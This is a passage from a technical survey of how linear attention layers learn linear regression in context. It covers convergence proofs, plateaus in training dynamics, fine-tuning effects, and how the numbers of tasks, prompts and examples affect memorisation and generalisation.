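where θ lists the (d + 1)² weights that affect the output and H is a symmetric matrix computed from the prompt. H has negative as well as positive eigenvalues, so the quadratic form isn't convex. The squared error is then a fourth-degree polynomial in the weights, and its average gradient follows from the averages of products of H's entries.

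The proof next restricts the start. With (uᵀ, v) again as the last row of W_PV, and A and bᵀ as the blocks of W_KQ, training begins with

u = 0, b = 0, v = σ and A = σΘΘᵀ,

where Θ is any nonzero matrix scaled so that ΘΘᵀ has Frobenius norm 1. (The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.) One can draw a matrix with random entries, multiply it by its own transpose and rescale the result. The scale σ must satisfy

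σ²‖Γ‖√d < 2,

where ‖Γ‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Γ. For inputs with variances 4 and 1 and ten examples per prompt, Γ has eigenvalues 4.9 and 1.6, so σ must be below about 0.54.

The blocks u and b stay at zero throughout training. This follows from the symmetry between w and −w: reversing the signs of u and b together leaves the population loss unchanged, so the loss has no slope in those directions at u = b = 0. Only A and v move, and gradient flow becomes

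dA/dt = vΛ² − v²ΓΛAΛ

dv/dt = tr(Λ²Aᵀ) − v·tr(ΓΛAΛAᵀ).

The first equation shows that if v is not zero, dA/dt vanishes only when vA = Γ⁻¹, which is the condition for a global minimum. Training can therefore get stuck only if v goes to zero, and the rest of the proof rules this out.

Multiplying the first equation by Aᵀ and taking the trace gives the same right-hand side as multiplying the second by v, so v² − ‖A‖² is constant, where ‖A‖ is the Frobenius norm. Both terms equal σ² at the start, so the two layers of weights remain balanced, meaning v² = ‖A‖².

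The condition on σ guarantees that the initial layer has a lower loss than a layer that always predicts zero. A layer with v = 0 always predicts zero, and gradient flow never raises the loss, so v can't reach 0. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett use this argument to derive an explicit positive lower bound on v. In the one-dimensional example, the condition is σ²Γ < 2, which holds exactly when the initial layer, with v = a = σ, has a lower loss than one that predicts zero. Gradient flow in that example also converges from larger initial values with v = a, so the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

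With v bounded away from zero, they derive a Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality:

‖∇L‖² ≥ μ(L − L_min), for some μ > 0.

The loss is steep wherever it is well above its minimum, so the training path is flat only at the minimum. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², so the gap L − L_min shrinks at least as fast as e^(−μt).

The weights converge to

v = ‖Γ⁻¹‖^(1/2) and A = Γ⁻¹ / ‖Γ⁻¹‖^(1/2),

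again with the Frobenius norm. Their product is Γ⁻¹. Infinitely many pairs have this product, and the balance condition selects one of them. For variances 4 and 1 and ten examples, v ends at about 0.81 and A is diagonal with entries of about 0.25 and 0.77.

### What the starting condition excludes

The theorem does not cover an ordinary random start, in which every entry of every matrix gets its own random value. Such a start has nonzero u and b, a block A that is neither symmetric nor positive semidefinite, and no exact balance between v and A. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett leave to future work both random starts the theorem does not cover and stochastic gradient descent, which takes finite steps on random batches of prompts.

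In the one-dimensional example, the exclusion matters little. Gradient flow ends at the saddle only if it starts with a = −v exactly, which has probability zero when the weights are drawn independently at random. If the weights have opposite signs but different sizes, the smaller one changes sign and gradient flow continues to a minimum, though it passes the saddle very slowly when it starts close to a = −v. The calculation also keeps u and b at zero, so it doesn't show what happens when all blocks start at random.

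Jin, Balasubramanian and Lai (2024), in *In-context Learning for Mixture of Linear Regressions*, relax some of the other assumptions. Their version allows noisy labels and any distribution of task vectors with mean zero, but requires inputs with identity covariance. With B for the average of wwᵀ and σ_y² for the variance of the label noise, the limit is

P = [ ((N+1)/N) B + ((tr B + σ_y²)/N) I ]⁻¹ B.

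This formula is correct when one task vector generates the whole prompt. The mixture model in the rest of the paper draws a new vector from a fixed set for each example. If the vectors in that set average to zero, the examples contain no information about the query's label, and the best layer would output zero.

Their starting weights are as special as the original ones and also depend on B. They also trained four-layer transformers with Adam from fully random Gaussian weights and still obtained accurate predictions. They have no proof of why this works, but suggest that the large number of weights may help. These experiments make it likely that the structured starting weights are needed more for the proof than for training, although the networks were deeper than those the theorem covers.

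### Merged matrices: one wait and one drop

A convergence guarantee doesn't describe how the weights change during training. The rate μ above is also very pessimistic for small initial weights, because it shrinks in proportion to σ². *Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Attention* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the whole course of training from small weights, for layers with several heads.

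A merged layer with u = b = 0 computes the same function as a two-layer linear network whose inputs are the d² entries of g x_queryᵀ. The value weights form one layer of this network and the merged key-query matrices form the other. Existing convergence proofs for such networks therefore also apply to attention with several heads. The only fixed points of the training dynamics are the unstable one with all weights at zero and the global minima.

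Training from small weights therefore starts near the saddle and has to leave it. The time this takes is approximately

(1/‖Λ²‖) ln(1/w₀),

where w₀ is the initial norm of a layer's weights and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. The loss hardly changes during this period and then drops abruptly.

For Λ = I and very small starting weights, they obtain the exact time course. The prediction is s(t)·g·x_query, where the number s(t) follows

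ds/dt = 2√d · s(1 − cs), with c = 1 + (d + 1)/N.

This is logistic growth. While s is small, it grows in proportion to its size, and it later levels off at 1/c, the optimal step size. With d = 4, N = 31 and w₀ = 0.01, s reaches 10% of its final value at time 1.9 and 90% at time 3.0. Starting from w₀ = 0.001 moves these times to 3.0 and 4.1, so the loss drops later but just as fast.

### Separate matrices: a series of plateaus

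Real transformers train the key and query matrices separately. In the simplest version, each head has a single key vector kᵢ, a single query vector qᵢ and a value weight vᵢ, and the prediction is

ŷ = Σᵢ vᵢ (g·kᵢ)(qᵢ·x_query).

With at least d heads, this layer can produce the same outputs as the merged one. Its loss has the same global minimum, but every term is a product of three trained quantities instead of two. Zhang, Singh and colleagues show that, as a result, training has 2^d fixed points at which the layer computes different functions. At each one, the layer has fitted a different subset of the inputs' principal directions (the eigenvectors of Λ) and ignores the rest.

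When the weights start small, training visits d + 1 of these points in a fixed order, fitting the input directions from largest variance to smallest. At each drop in the loss, the key and query vectors of one head grow and line up with a new direction, while the other heads barely change. In simulations with d = 4, N = 31, four heads and input variances of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the loss dropped four times from each of six random starts, and the losses on the plateaus matched the predicted values.

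When the inputs have variances 4 and 1 and each prompt contains ten noiseless examples, the loss drops twice during training. For the task vector (1, 3) and the query (2, 1), the correct answer is 5. The third column of the table gives the prediction averaged over the examples in the prompt, and the last column gives the squared error averaged over all tasks and queries.

| Stage of training | Diagonal of P | Average prediction for this query | Expected squared error |
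|---|---|---|---|
| First plateau | 0, 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Second plateau | 1/4.9, 0 | 1.63 | 1.73 |
| End | 1/4.9, 1/1.6 | 3.51 | 1.11 |

On the second plateau, the layer uses only the first input to predict. This is approximately principal component regression, which keeps only the m directions in which the inputs vary most and fits a linear function of those. The layer does this in context, since it still estimates the weight of the first input from each new prompt. If training stopped there, the layer could still learn in context, but only about half of the task vector. With very long prompts, its average prediction for this query would be 2, and more examples would not bring it closer to 5.

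Zhang, Singh and colleagues approximate the growth of a head along a direction with variance λ by a single equation,

dv/dt = λ²v² − λ²γv⁵,

where γ is the eigenvalue of Γ in that direction. For small v the second term is negligible, and growing from v₀ to a sizeable value takes a time of about 1/(λ²v₀). The second direction in the example therefore takes about 16 times as long as the first. Starting from weights one tenth as large also makes the wait ten times as long, whereas for merged matrices it only adds a constant. The equation rests on an assumed form for the weights, not on a full proof, but its numerical solution closely followed the simulated value weights.

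The merged layer has no such intermediate plateau because one value weight v multiplies all of A. v grows as the layer fits the first direction, and the term vΛ² in the equation for A then immediately increases the entry for the second. In the example with variances 4 and 1, the second entry still grows more slowly than the first, so the loss falls more slowly towards the end.

Practical models lie between the two cases, since each head has several key and query vectors that share one value weight in this problem. If a head has R of each, Zhang, Singh and colleagues find clear plateaus only when the number of fitted directions is a multiple of R. For d = 8, they saw eight plateaus with R = 1, four clear ones with R = 2 and two with R = 4. Fitting a head's first direction requires its value weight to grow from almost nothing, but the head then fits the remaining R − 1 directions quickly.

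Larger initial weights also shortened the plateaus in both kinds of layer, and at the largest initial scale tested, the loss decayed smoothly. With a softmax added, the loss still dropped once in the merged layer and several times in the separate one.

From a random start, training must first align the key and query vectors with the right directions. A special start can remove this step. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), the key and query matrices begin as small multiples of the identity. Their eigenvectors are therefore correct from the beginning and stay fixed, so training only has to scale the features along these directions.

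Whether heads are learned one at a time also depends on the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) studies Muon, which gives all directions of a weight matrix's update roughly the same size. In an idealised version with infinitely small steps, linear attention learns all its heads at the same time. The derivation stacks the key and query vectors of all heads into two matrices, which changes what Muon does, but an experiment without this stacking showed the same effect. The sequence of plateaus therefore comes from gradient descent from small weights, and the architecture alone doesn't produce it.

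Merging can also affect the result when training data are limited. *Spin glass model of in-context learning* (2024) compares the two forms on a finite number n of pretraining prompts. When n was large compared with d², both reached a similar diagonal matrix, the optimal solution. When n was below d², the separate matrices ended with a lower error on new prompts. Results about where training on the population loss ends therefore hold despite the merging, but results about the path training takes, or about training on few prompts, may not.

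### Making the problem convex

One can avoid the saddle by training fewer weights. In the one-dimensional example, fixing v = 1 leaves the loss ½(1 − 2a + Γa²), which is a parabola in a. From a = 0, gradient flow gives

a(t) = (1 − e^(−Γt)) / Γ.

The loss starts to fall immediately, and training reaches the same minimum from every starting point. If v is trained too, a run that starts at v = a = 0 stays there.

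Wu and colleagues work with a convex problem of this kind when they treat P as the only parameter. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning*, Bai and Huang (November 2026) obtain one by fixing the value matrix at the identity. The prediction for each prompt is then z·θ, where θ contains the d(d + 1) remaining weights and z contains products of the prompt's entries. With a penalty of strength λ on large weights, the loss over n prompts is quadratic in θ, and gradient flow has the exact solution

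θ(t) = e^(−Ct) θ(0) + C⁻¹(I − e^(−Ct)) c.

Here C is λI plus the average of zzᵀ over the training prompts, and c is the average of z times the query's correct label. The weights approach their final value exponentially along each eigenvector of C, at a rate equal to its eigenvalue.

This solution applies to a particular finite set of prompts, unlike the proofs on the population loss. For d = 10 and N = 100, the layer has 110 trainable weights. With ten training prompts, the training loss fell almost to zero while the error on new prompts rose, so the layer memorised its training prompts. With 100 training prompts, the error on new prompts fell throughout training. Gradient descent simulations agreed with the formula in both cases.

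A convex model has no saddle, so it can't explain how training gets past one. It also lacks the long plateau before a sudden drop in loss, the dependence of the plateau's length on the size of the starting weights, and the balance between value and key-query weights. It does preserve some of the order in which directions are learned. With v = 1 and inputs of variance 4 and 1, training on the population loss still fits the first direction 49 times faster than the second, but both begin to improve immediately. A convex model can therefore be used to study which solution a given set of prompts leads to, but it can't show that an ordinary attention layer, which also trains its value matrix, will reach that solution.

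### Fine-tuning can erase the solution

Further training on a different objective can remove the gradient-step solution. This happens when Lee and colleagues fine-tune all the weights of their pretrained layer to perform a single task, w₀, without in-context examples.

Their layer shows why. Each token has an extra entry that is always 1, and W_KQ has an extra weight q that multiplies two such entries. The score between example i and the query is xᵢᵀA x_query + q. With no examples in the prompt, the query attends only to itself, and the prediction is

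(u·x_query)(x_queryᵀA x_query + q).

Pretraining gave A = Λ⁻¹, u = 0 and q = 0. Matching w₀·x_query for every query requires the second bracket to be constant, so x_queryᵀA x_query must be zero for every x_query. This rules out an exact fit with A = Λ⁻¹, the matrix that carries out the gradient step. Lee and colleagues' solution has A = 0 and qu = w₀.

All tokens then receive the same score. When the prompt does contain examples, the layer averages u·xᵢ + vyᵢ over them without comparing any xᵢ with the query. Both terms have mean zero, so the prediction tends to zero as the prompt gets longer, even for the task w₀.

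Fine-tuning only the value matrix leaves A = Λ⁻¹ in place. The layer stores a trace of the task in u = w₀/(d + 4), and with unlimited examples of a task w its implicit estimate is

vw + w₀/(d + 4).

With v = 1, the stored trace adds the same small error to every task. Lee and colleagues also consider adding prompts with examples of w₀ to the fine-tuning data. For long prompts, this lowers v to (d + 3)/(d + 4), which makes the estimate for w₀ exact but doubles the error for the opposite task, −w₀. The squared error for −w₀ rises from 1/(d + 4)² to 4/(d + 4)² of the variance of w₀·x_query, or from 0.17% to 0.69% for d = 20.

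These results compare minimisers and do not follow the weights during fine-tuning, so they don't determine how much of A remains if fine-tuning stops early. In experiments with d = 5 and 20 examples per prompt, the errors of trained layers matched the formulas. Layers with two heads, or with separate key and query matrices, behaved similarly.

Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in the language model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. They fine-tuned it to answer humanities questions without examples in the prompt. Updating all weights improved those answers but lowered accuracy on prompts with seven examples. Updating only the value matrices gave a comparable improvement and preserved accuracy on prompts with examples. Adding prompts with examples to the fine-tuning further raised seven-example accuracy on humanities questions but reduced it on science and mathematics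 questions. These results agree with the theory only qualitatively, and Lee and colleagues caution that the model may already have undergone instruction tuning, which the theory leaves out.

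## How many tasks, prompts and examples are needed

The convergence proofs assume infinitely many pretraining prompts, each with a new task vector. Actual pretraining data have a finite number of labelled examples per prompt (N), prompts (n) and distinct task vectors (k). If every prompt has its own task, k equals n. But 50 task vectors can supply a million different prompts, because each prompt draws new inputs and new label noise.

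### Examples per prompt

With noiseless labels, the pretrained layer applies the estimate Γ⁻¹Sw to the query, where S is the average of xᵢxᵢᵀ over the M examples of the test prompt. Zhang and colleagues compute the expected squared error of this estimate exactly. For inputs with identity covariance, their formula gives the following error as a share of the variance of the correct answer:

[ (d+1)/M + ((d+1)/N)² ] / (1 + (d+1)/N)².

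For d = 20, this works out as follows.

| Examples at test, M | Pretrained with N = 40 | Pretrained with N = 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 34% | 48% |
| 400 | 14% | 5% |
| unlimited | 12% | 0.25% |

The term with M comes from chance differences between S and the true covariance Λ, which average out as the test prompt grows. The term with N comes from the shrinkage that the layer learned in pretraining. With unlimited test examples, S equals Λ and the estimate becomes Γ⁻¹Λw rather than w. For d = 20 and N = 40, the estimate is 0.66w. The weights contain the factor 0.66 and do not change at test time, so extra examples can't remove the remaining 12%.

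For general Λ the two terms are of order 1/M and 1/N². In the language of the earlier definition, the layer in-context learns the linear functions up to an error η, and Zhang and colleagues show that η is at most

(1 + 2d + c d²) · tr Λ / N²,

where c is the ratio of the largest input variance to the smallest. The 1/N² rate only applies once N is well above d. With N = 10 and d = 20, for instance, the layer still has an error of 46% on unlimited examples.

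Longer pretraining prompts are not always better. At M = 40, the layer pretrained on 40 examples has a lower error than the one pretrained on 400, because the latter shrinks a noisy estimate too little. Wu and colleagues compare the layer with ridge regression, the best possible predictor here, when the label noise is at least comparable in size to the signal. The error of ridge regression beyond the unavoidable noise is of order

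ψ² Σᵢ min(μ_M, λᵢ), with μ_M of order σ²/(ψ²M),

where the λᵢ are the input variances along the principal directions. A direction whose variance exceeds μ_M is learnable from M examples and contributes μ_M. The others contribute their whole variance. The linear attention layer has the same error plus a term proportional to (μ_M − μ_N)², which vanishes when M = N.

The extra term can increase the layer's error substantially when the test prompts are much shorter than the pretraining prompts. If the variances fall as λᵢ = i^(−a) with a > 1, ridge regression has an error of order M^(1/a)/M, while the layer has an error of order N^(1/a)/M. For a = 2 and pretraining prompts 100 times as long as the test prompts, the layer's error is about ten times as large.

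Even at M = N, the layer matches ridge regression only up to a constant factor. For example, when d = 20, M = N = 40 and the label noise has the same variance as the signal, the layer's excess error is 51% of the signal variance. Ridge regression's is about 41%, according to Lu and colleagues' high-dimensional formula. Without noise, the two no longer match even up to a constant factor, because least squares then makes no error.

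### Pretraining prompts

The best preconditioner P is a d × d matrix, and training has to estimate its d² entries from n prompts. Wu and colleagues study stochastic gradient descent that uses each prompt once, with a step size that shrinks over time. Every prompt has a new task in their setup, so the "pretraining tasks" in their title are also prompts. They bound the amount by which the trained layer's error exceeds that of the best layer. Part of the bound is the distance that gradient descent would still have to travel on the population loss. The rest comes from the randomness of a finite training set and is of order

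(ψ² tr Λ + σ²) · D_eff / n_eff, with n_eff = n / log n.

The effective dimension D_eff is

D_eff = Σᵢ Σⱼ min{1, (n_eff γ λᵢ λ̃ⱼ)²},

where γ is the initial step size and the λ̃ⱼ are the eigenvalues of E[ggᵀ], the second moment of the averages g that the layer computes from its prompts. Each pair (i, j) corresponds to one entry of P, written in the principal directions of the inputs. The entry counts fully if both directions vary enough for gradient descent to fit it within n prompts, and hardly at all if they don't. D_eff is therefore roughly the number of entries that training actually fits, and that pick up noise from the training prompts as a result.

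When all input variances are equal and n is large, every entry counts, so D_eff = d². The excess error is then of order d²/n up to logarithms, so for d = 20 training needs many more than 400 prompts. When each variance is half the previous one, the bound is of order (N² + log² n)/n, which does not depend on d. Wu and colleagues describe this as pretraining with a small number of tasks. But the bound requires n to be much larger than N³, which means well over a million prompts if each has 100 examples. Decaying variances therefore reduce the number of prompts needed mainly when d is very large and the prompts are short.

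These bounds hold up to unknown constants. Lu and colleagues instead compute the error itself, in the limit where N and k grow in proportion to d and n grows in proportion to d². They motivate these proportions with a counting argument. A prompt needs on the order of d examples to determine a task vector with d entries. Pretraining needs on the order of d task vectors to estimate the covariance of the task distribution, and on the order of d² prompts to fit about d² weights.

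In their model, the inputs have covariance I/d and the task vectors covariance I, so the noiseless labels have variance 1. They set u = 0 in the value matrix and fit the remaining d(d + 1) weights directly to the n prompts, with a penalty on large weights that they then let go to zero. Training and test prompts have the same length. If N/d and k/d are both very large, the expected squared error on new tasks is

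1 − t + σ²/(1 − t) for t < 1, and σ²t/(t − 1) for t > 1, where t = n/d².

| n/d² | Error with noise variance 0.01 |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 1.01 |
| 1.1 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.02 |

At n = 0.99d², the trained layer does no better than one that always answers zero, which has an error of 1.01. The error diverges at n = d² and then falls again, a pattern known as double descent. With fewer prompts than weights, many settings of the weights reproduce all the training labels exactly, and the vanishing penalty selects the smallest of them. With as many prompts as weights, only one setting fits exactly, and reproducing the noise in the labels generally takes very large weights. With more prompts than weights, no exact fit exists, and the noise begins to average out. A stronger penalty flattens the peak.

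*Landau theory of quenched criticality in linear in-context learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) explains why the error diverges by solving the same model in two ways. The simpler calculation averages over training sets before solving for the weights, and the resulting error has no peak. The full calculation solves for the weights of each training set separately. Near n = d², these weights differ enormously from one training set to the next, and this variation makes the error diverge.

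The two theories give similar estimates of the number of prompts needed. Above the peak, the error in Lu and colleagues' formula exceeds the noise variance by σ²/(t − 1), which is close to σ²d²/n when n is large. When the input variances are equal, Wu and colleagues' bound falls at the same rate, apart from the logarithm. Their bound has no peak, plausibly because a single pass with shrinking steps never fits the training labels exactly. It also covers unequal variances, where it can be much smaller, while Lu and colleagues treat only inputs that vary equally in all directions.

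Lu and colleagues' derivation includes heuristic steps that they describe as plausible but not rigorous. Their simulations with d = 100 closely follow the predicted curves, including the peak. They also found the d² scaling of the peak in transformers with softmax attention and more than one block.

### The experiment with a fixed pool of tasks

If the prompts come from a fixed pool of k tasks, a model can sensibly answer a query either by working out which task in the pool the examples come from or by estimating w from the examples as if any vector were possible. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) tested which of these a transformer learns.

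Pretraining uses a fixed pool of k task vectors w₁, …, w_k, drawn once from a Gaussian with identity covariance. Each training prompt combines a random vector from this pool with new inputs and new noise. In the main experiments, the dimension d is 8, a prompt has up to 16 examples, and the noise variance is 0.25. The model is a GPT-2-style transformer with eight layers, two heads per layer and 128-dimensional embeddings, so it is much larger than a single linear layer. It trains for 500,000 steps with 256 prompts per step, or 128 million prompts in total. After training, the model is tested on tasks from the pool and on new tasks from the same Gaussian.

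The best predictor for the pool, which will be called the memorising solution, is the average of the pool's vectors weighted by how well each explains the examples:

ŵ = Σⱼ pⱼwⱼ, with pⱼ proportional to exp( −Σᵢ (yᵢ − wⱼ·xᵢ)² / 2σ² ).

The best predictor for new tasks, the generalising solution, is ridge regression with λ = σ².

Suppose d = 1, the pool contains only the tasks 1 and 4, and the noise variance is 0.25. If the prompt comes from task 1 and has the single example (1, 1), the memorising solution gives 1.00 and the generalising solution gives 0.80. If the prompt comes from a new task, w = 2, and has the single example (1, 2), the memorising solution gives 1.01 and the generalising solution gives 1.60. With four copies of that example, the generalising solution gives 1.88, but the memorising solution gives 1.00 because the extra examples shift even more of its weight to task 1, which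 is the wrong task.

The pretraining loss involves only the pool's tasks, so a perfectly trained model would implement the memorising solution. With pools of up to about 64 tasks, the transformers of Raventós and colleagues did roughly that, performing nearly optimally on the pool's tasks and poorly on new ones. With larger pools, the transformers came closer to ridge regression and did much better on new tasks than the memorising solution, but their pretraining loss was higher than it could have been.

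The researchers then increased the number of prompts per task while keeping the pool fixed. For pools of up to 2¹⁴ tasks (16,384), this moved the model's predictions away from ridge regression, as one would expect if more data from the same tasks led the model to memorise them. For pools of 2¹⁵ tasks or more, it moved the predictions closer to ridge regression. The threshold was the same with larger batches and longer training. Raventós and colleagues conclude that in the limit of unlimited prompts per task, the transformer would switch abruptly from memorising tasks to ridge regression as the pool grew.

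They also followed a smaller transformer, whose threshold lay between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, during training. With small pools, its predictions first approached ridge regression and later moved away from it. This turning point came later for larger pools, roughly in proportion to k^0.47. Above 2¹⁰ tasks, no turning point appeared, even when they trained four times as long.

If a transformer only remembered the pool imprecisely, it would behave like the memorising solution with each task vector blurred into a small cloud. Raventós and colleagues tested this blurred predictor with the best amount of blur, and the transformer still did better on new tasks. On tasks halfway between two in the pool, the transformer matched ridge regression when the pool had 2¹⁵ tasks, but not when it had 2⁵ or 2¹⁰.

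The threshold was about 2¹⁴, 2¹⁵ and 2¹⁶ tasks for d = 8, 16 and 32, so it grew in proportion to d. The memorising solution needs a pool that covers the space of possible tasks, whose volume grows exponentially with d. The threshold also depends on the model and how it is trained, so the figure of 2¹⁴ can't be carried over to other networks. Weight decay, which penalises large weights, lowered the threshold but made the predictions less accurate. In the small transformer, more layers or wider embeddings raised it.

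### The linear layer's transition at k = d

Lu and colleagues set out to explain these results with their solvable model. As their measure of memorisation they take the error on new tasks minus the error on the pool's tasks. When the prompts are very long and n/d² grows in step with N/d, this gap is

(1 − k/d) · (1 + c σ²/(1 + σ²)) for k < d, and 0 for k > d,

where c is the ratio of n/d² to N/d. With σ² = 0.01 and c = 0.2, the gap is 0.50 for k = d/2 and 0.10 for k = 0.9d. For prompts of finite length the change is smoother, and the gap falls in proportion to 1/k when k is large.

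Jin and colleagues' formula for the best preconditioner, P, explains why the transition is at k = d. For inputs with identity covariance, P depends on the tasks only through B, the average of wwᵀ over the pool. As N grows, P approaches the projection onto the span of the pool's vectors. If k < d, that span has at most k of the d dimensions, and the layer discards any component of w outside it. On average, a fraction 1 − k/d of a new task's squared length lies outside the span, and this fraction is the gap in the noiseless case. Once k reaches d, the pool's vectors span the whole space, so the layer discards nothing.

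The number of tasks also limits how much additional prompts can help. Kim and colleagues count the directions in weight space along which the training loss does not change. With infinitely long prompts, k tasks determine at most dk of the d(d + 1) weights. For d = 100 and k = 50, that is at most 5,000 of 10,100 weights, even with a million prompts.

Long prompts can then do harm if nothing penalises large weights. Lu and colleagues find that for k below both d and n/d, the error on new tasks grows without limit as N/d increases. In the directions that the pool doesn't span, the average g contains only a little random scatter, which shrinks as the prompts get longer. The fit divides by the tiny variance of this scatter and so produces huge weights, which do damage as soon as a new task has a component in those directions. Lu and colleagues attribute this divergence to the vanishing penalty.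 With k > d and n > d², the error for long prompts stays finite:

σ² + σ² · (k/d) / [ (k/d − 1)(n/d² − 1) ].

For σ² = 0.01 and n = 2d², it is 0.12 with k = 1.1d and 0.03 with k = 2d. An unlimited number of tasks lowers it only to 0.02, so a few times d tasks are almost as good as infinitely many.

Both transitions happen at a number of tasks proportional to d, and Lu and colleagues interpret theirs as reproducing the one in the experiment. But the constants are very different. The linear layer changes at k = d, and the larger transformers of Raventós and colleagues change at about 2,000d. With d = 8, the formula gives a transition at eight tasks, though the transformers were still memorising at that number.

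### Generalising before memorising

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, say this mismatch arises because a linear attention layer cannot express the memorising solution. The layer's output is a cubic polynomial in the prompt's entries, while the memorising solution contains exponentials of squared errors. Such a model therefore can't show transience, in which a model first generalises and then loses this ability as it learns to memorise. The smaller transformer of Raventós and colleagues showed transience with pools of up to 2¹⁰ tasks.

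In Lu and colleagues' model, memorisation can only mean that the weights fit the pool's covariance better than the covariance of tasks in general. The layer never identifies an individual task. Two pools with the same B lead to the same best P, even if they share no task vectors. A linear layer can also overfit its training prompts, as Bai and Huang's did with only ten, but this is different from memorising tasks.

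To capture the full transition, Turnbull and Simon replace attention with kernel regression. This method predicts the answer to a new prompt from the answers to the training prompts, using a measure of similarity between prompts. Training doesn't change that measure, so the method learns no new features of its data. Turnbull and Simon write the memorising solution as a sum of polynomials of increasing degree and show, with some approximations, that kernel regression learns the lower-degree terms first as n grows.

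The degree-one term is the product of the pool's mean task with the query. The degree-three term adds up products of an input, its label and the query. If the pool has mean zero and identity covariance, this term is approximately

N/(N + d + 1) · g·x_query,

which is exactly the prediction of the best linear attention layer without noise. The terms of degree five, seven and so on depend on finer statistics of the pool. Degree five involves its skewness, a measure of asymmetry, and degree seven its excess kurtosis, which measures how heavy its tails are compared with a Gaussian's. For a true Gaussian, all these finer statistics are zero. The generalising solution is therefore approximately the memorising solution cut off after degree three, and a model generalises while it still underfits its training objective. A larger pool helps because its statistics are closer to those of a Gaussian,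 which makes the memorising terms smaller.

Kernel regression needs about N²d²/2 prompts to learn the degree-three term, or 7,200 for d = 8 and N = 15, whereas linear attention needs on the order of d². Turnbull and Simon stopped their kernel experiments at 50,000 prompts, before memorisation set in, so the later rise in error is only a prediction for kernel regression. They did observe it in a random-feature network, whose hidden features stay fixed at their random starting values. The network's error on new tasks was lowest once it had learned the degree-three term, after roughly a million prompts, and rose again beyond about ten million.

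The theory also predicts that a very small pool of tasks can be enough if it has the right statistics. Turnbull and Simon chose four task vectors in three dimensions with mean zero and identity covariance. A random-feature network trained on them generalised almost perfectly and had not begun to memorise after a billion prompts.

Their most informative test uses 12-layer transformers, which do learn features. Each was trained on a pool of 256 tasks with d = 8, 16 examples and noise variance 0.25, the setting of Raventós and colleagues. The pools all had mean zero and identity covariance, and differed mainly in their excess kurtosis. All the transformers first approached ridge regression. The one with an ordinary Gaussian pool then began to memorise. One whose pool had 0.3 times the usual kurtosis began later, and one whose pool had no excess kurtosis kept generalising until training ended.

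This is good evidence that the number of tasks isn't all that matters, since 256 is far below the threshold of 2¹⁴. Turnbull and Simon go further and say that how Gaussian the tasks are matters, "not how many there are". That is too strong, because fewer than d tasks can't have identity covariance, whichever tasks one chooses. There is a minimum number of tasks, and above it their distribution matters as well.

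The two accounts also differ on what happens above Raventós and colleagues' threshold. In the kernel theory, a model always memorises if it gets enough prompts, though a large pool can delay this enormously. Raventós and colleagues expect a transformer above the threshold never to memorise, and their long runs support this, since they show no turning points. But a finite run looks the same whether memorisation is impossible or just very slow, so these experiments can't settle the question.

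### Which tasks the model sees

Lu and colleagues draw the pretraining tasks and the new test tasks from the same distribution. Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, extend the model to tasks with covariance C_train in pretraining and C_test at test. The distribution of the inputs doesn't change. The error becomes the sum of two parts, and only one of them depends on how the two covariances line up:

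e_misalign = tr(C_test K) / d.

C_train, N, k, n and the noise determine the matrix K. K has the same principal directions as C_train but in the opposite order, so a direction in which the pretraining tasks vary a lot adds little error at test time. Letey and colleagues prove this ordering for n > d² and conjecture that it also holds for other n.

Letey and colleagues explain the idea with the simpler measure tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d, which ignores the effects of finite data and is lower for easier test tasks. In two dimensions, suppose the pretraining tasks have variances 1.5 and 0.5. Test tasks with the same variances score 1. If the same total variance lies entirely along the first direction, the score falls to 0.67, and if it lies entirely along the second, the score rises to 2. The easiest test tasks are therefore more concentrated than the pretraining tasks, and Letey and colleagues prove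 that this also holds for their full formula when n > d².

Pretraining on more tasks can increase the error on test tasks that are poorly aligned with the pretraining tasks. In one example, the variance of the pretraining tasks falls linearly from the strongest direction to the weakest. As the number of pretraining tasks, k, grew, the error fell steadily on test tasks from the same distribution. On poorly aligned test tasks, the error could rise with k, or fall and then rise.

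Pretraining on a different task distribution from the test distribution can lower test error. Letey and colleagues let the variance of the test tasks along the i-th direction fall as i^(−0.9) and varied how steeply the variance of the pretraining tasks fell. With few pretraining tasks, a steeper fall in pretraining gave a lower test error than an exact match, because the layer learned a few important directions well instead of many poorly. The benefit shrank as the number of pretraining tasks grew, and too steep a fall left out directions that the test tasks needed.

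The measure also works outside the solvable model. For a two-layer transformer with softmax attention and d = 20, its rank correlation with the test error was 0.99, where 1 would mean it ordered all the test distributions correctly. The simple alignment measure tr(C_test C_train⁻¹)/d reached 0.96, so the exact formula added little predictive power in this test.

In an extreme case of structure, all task vectors lie in a common subspace of dimension r < d. Takanami, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026), in *Learning Linear Regression with Low-Rank Tasks In-Context*, solve the linear attention model for this case and find a transition at r = k, where the pool has just enough tasks to span the subspace. This generalises the result of Lu and colleagues. The number of tasks a linear layer needs depends on the dimension of the subspace, which can be much smaller than d.

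Their formulas for noiseless labels and very long pretraining prompts give the errors below, with k = d/2, n = 4d² and M = 4d. A layer that always answers zero has an error of 1.

| Dimension r of the subspace | Tasks in the pool | New tasks in the subspace | New tasks in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2d | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.92 |
| 0.5d | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.73 |
| 0.8d | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.73 |

When r is below k, the layer performs as well on new tasks from the subspace as on the tasks it trained on. It does this by projecting its estimate onto the subspace, so it fails on tasks outside the subspace. When r is above k, the pool doesn't cover the whole subspace, and the layer does much worse on new tasks from the subspace than on familiar ones.

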